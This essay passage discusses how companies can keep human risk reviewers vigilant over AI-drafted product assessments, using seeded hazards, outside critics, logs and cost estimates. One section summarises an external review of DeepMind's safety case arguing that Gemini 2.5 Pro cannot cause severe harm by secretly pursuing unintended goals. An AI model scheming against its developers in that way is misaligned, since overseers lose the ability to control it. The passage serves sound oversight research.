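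Experts are affected too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the known cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

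The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But all six readers later found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those seven were visible.

The rarest targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

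Nearly every product feature has some hazards, but the AI's list rarely omits a serious one, and such omissions become rarer as the AI improves. If the visual experiments are a guide, people should then miss a larger share of the serious hazards the AI omits. The effect may be larger or smaller in risk review, because reading a design document differs from scanning an image.

### Seeded cases at airports and in product reviews

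Airports deal with rare threats by adding false ones. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

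Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threat images, but 34% of the images looked unrealistic. For example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A high score may partly reflect skill at spotting fakes.

Seeded cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones and added extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment this raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, detection improved only for that letter.

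Seeding does not always work, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also caused more false alarms.

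To test whether reviewers are still scrutinising the AI's assessments, a company could take a real feature and secretly delete one serious hazard from its assessment before the reviewer sees it. The feature should be real because a good reviewer would soon expose a fictional one by asking to speak to the engineers. If the AI had correctly warned that the contacts tool could suggest a violent parent as a contact, the company would remove that warning and see whether the reviewer raised the danger. The software would restore the warning before anyone could approve the launch.

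Deleting the AI's warnings measures omission errors under realistic conditions, but only for hazards the AI can find. The company also needs cases based on hazards that AI reviewers missed and users later reported, with names and details changed so that staff don't recognise them. It should vary the type of hazard, because staff who keep seeing seeded privacy leaks may get better at finding only those. The company should tell staff that it seeds cases, but not which ones.

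### An outside reviewer who argues against approval

The people who build a product usually also write the argument that it is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outsiders can find in such an argument. In a published safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), Google DeepMind had claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week examining the safety case for three months.

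Each team member first read the document alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out for itself how the model could cause harm, looked for counterexamples to each step of the argument, and wrote counter-cases.

The reviewers found that the document never defined "severe harm", so they had to use their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000.

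The reviewers' most important objection was to DeepMind's premise that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops less skilled people. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

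The review shows that critics can find serious gaps in a careful argument. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that the review changed any decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, and they had no comparison group of ordinary reviewers who read the same document.

Such a review takes about four person-months, so a company could do it for only a few products. For the contacts tool, one person from outside the product group could do a smaller version in half a day. Suppose the team claims that strangers can't reach children because the tool leaves out adult accounts. The outside critic would ask what counts as an adult account, learn that it depends on the birth date a user enters, and look for a counterexample, such as the man who registered as a 15-year-old and has three friends in the class.

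### Time, practice and the power to stop a launch

Some direct evidence supports protecting review time. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants assessing pathology images moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not that improved them. The AI's influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure. A company should therefore set a minimum review time based on how much there is to read, and accept launch delays when the review queue grows.

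The evidence for practising without AI comes from what happened to AccComp's accountants and, more weakly, from the Polish colonoscopy study. No one seems to have tested how much practice risk reviewers need to keep up their skills. A first read on every case already gives them some, as long as junior staff do it too. The company could also have each reviewer complete one review in ten without AI, then run the AI before launch as a safeguard.

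Giving a reviewer the power to stop a launch is also a matter of judgement. Reviewers without that power have less reason to look for serious hazards, because finding one only leads to an argument with the product team. It seems sensible to require someone outside that team to approve a launch, and to require any executive who overrules a refusal to do so in writing.

Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a record that a person accepted the work shows that someone had authority over the decision, but doesn't by itself establish that the work is correct. Tan proposes a separate rule for each part of a job, stating whether AI takes part, what evidence is enough, and what happens if the evidence falls short.

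Tan tried this on the design of an aircraft wing part. An AI wrote a program for the part's shape, which went forward only after passing 23 automatic checks. Later calculations gave acceptable stress values, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. The values therefore did not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer.

The contacts tool also needs different rules for different questions. Software can test whether the tool is off by default, but a person has to judge how easily a child could escape a persistent stranger. If nobody has tested the tool with false birth dates, the rule should be to send the question back for testing, however good the other results look.

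### A complete review of the contacts tool

The design below combines these measures. The hours are rough guesses, and no one appears to have tested the whole arrangement in risk review.

| Step | Who reads what | What the company logs | Staff hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | The product team answers specific questions and supplies a test version | Every draft and answer | Team's own time | Related experiments |
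| 2. First read | A reviewer reads the design documents and uses test accounts, without AI output | Hazards, ratings and unknowns, locked on submission | 4 | Experiments on other tasks |
| 3. AI read | The AI reads the same material but not the reviewer's list | Model version, instructions and output | 0 | One medical trial |
| 4. Compare | The reviewer answers the AI's questions, then sees the hazards missing from the first list | Each change, with a reason | 1 | Partly experiments, partly judgement |
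| 5. Oppose | A critic from outside the product group reads the documents, then both lists, and argues against launch | Objections and the team's replies | 4 | One case study and judgement |
| 6. Sign | A manager outside the product team reads the lists, objections and test results | Decision, reasons and time spent | 1 | Judgement |

In step 2, the reviewer might create an account for a fictional man who claims to be 15, have three test pupils accept him, and find that the tool then suggests him to the whole test class. In step 3, the AI might add the violent parent, whom the reviewer had forgotten. The critic might ask why the team rejected a simpler tool that suggests only friends of both families. The manager could refuse to sign until shared contacts no longer raise a new account's ranking and someone has repeated the test.

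If the reviewer and the AI give very different ratings, the critic should rate the hazard before seeing either rating. Breast screening programmes often settle disagreements between two readers in a similar way, as *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes. But *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that this method can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. The critic should therefore look for new hazards even when the reviewer's and the AI's lists agree.

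### Signs that scrutiny has lapsed

The log gives the company four useful measures, each of which can mislead if managers look at it alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: how often reviewers keep their own rating when the AI disagrees | Falls towards zero | The AI is nearly always right |
| Time per case | Shorter than it takes to read the documents | The features are simpler |
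| Serious hazards found only by people | Become rare | The AI has improved |
| Seeded hazards caught | The share falls | The new seeds are harder |

Calculating the override rate requires a record of each reviewer's first judgement. Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 cases and end up agreeing with the AI on 98. One agreed on 98 from the start and never changed their mind. The other disagreed on 20 at first, then switched to the AI's answer on 18 of them. Their final agreement rates are the same, but only the second reviewer may have stopped trusting their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that when a person's first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

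Switching to the AI's answer is sometimes right, so *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures both how often people switch and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. A company can do the same when it knows the correct answer, as it does with seeded cases.

Time spent is a weak measure of review quality. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists with AI support looked at less of each breast but became more accurate. Very short review times are still worth investigating, since nobody can scrutinise a 30-page design document in four minutes.

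Seeded cases are the most direct test, but a company can't judge one person on a few of them. If a reviewer catches 9 of 12 in a year, their true catch rate could be from about 43% to 95%. If 20 reviewers together catch 180 of 240, the team's rate is probably between about 70% and 80%, which is precise enough to show a large decline.

The measures are most useful together. If people find fewer hazards that the AI missed but catch as many seeded ones as before, the AI has probably improved. If both numbers fall and reviews get shorter, people have probably stopped searching, and the company should first check their workload, because retraining won't give them more time. The company could also give reviewers special credit for finding unusual hazards. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger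 effect than reward.

### When the cost is too high

The full design takes ten staff hours per feature, or $1,000 at $100 an hour. Reviewing 20,000 features a year this way would cost $20 million and take about 114 full-time staff. Reviewing only the 2,000 features that involve children, location data or contact between strangers would cost $2 million and take about 11.

Suppose the extra scrutiny prevents one serious harm in every 500 of those sensitive features. Preventing each harm then costs $500,000, which is easy to justify if the harm is an adult reaching a child. If it prevents one serious harm in every 100,000 changes to button colours and page layouts, preventing each costs $100 million, and the company would do far more good by spending the money elsewhere. Automatic approval with a random audit is enough for these changes because they are easily reversed.

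The design also wastes money if the company won't give reviewers the time or let them delay a launch. Reviewers would fill in the first read as quickly as the form allowed, and the log would make the review look more careful than it was. Such a company should admit that the AI makes the decision and spend the money on testing the AI.
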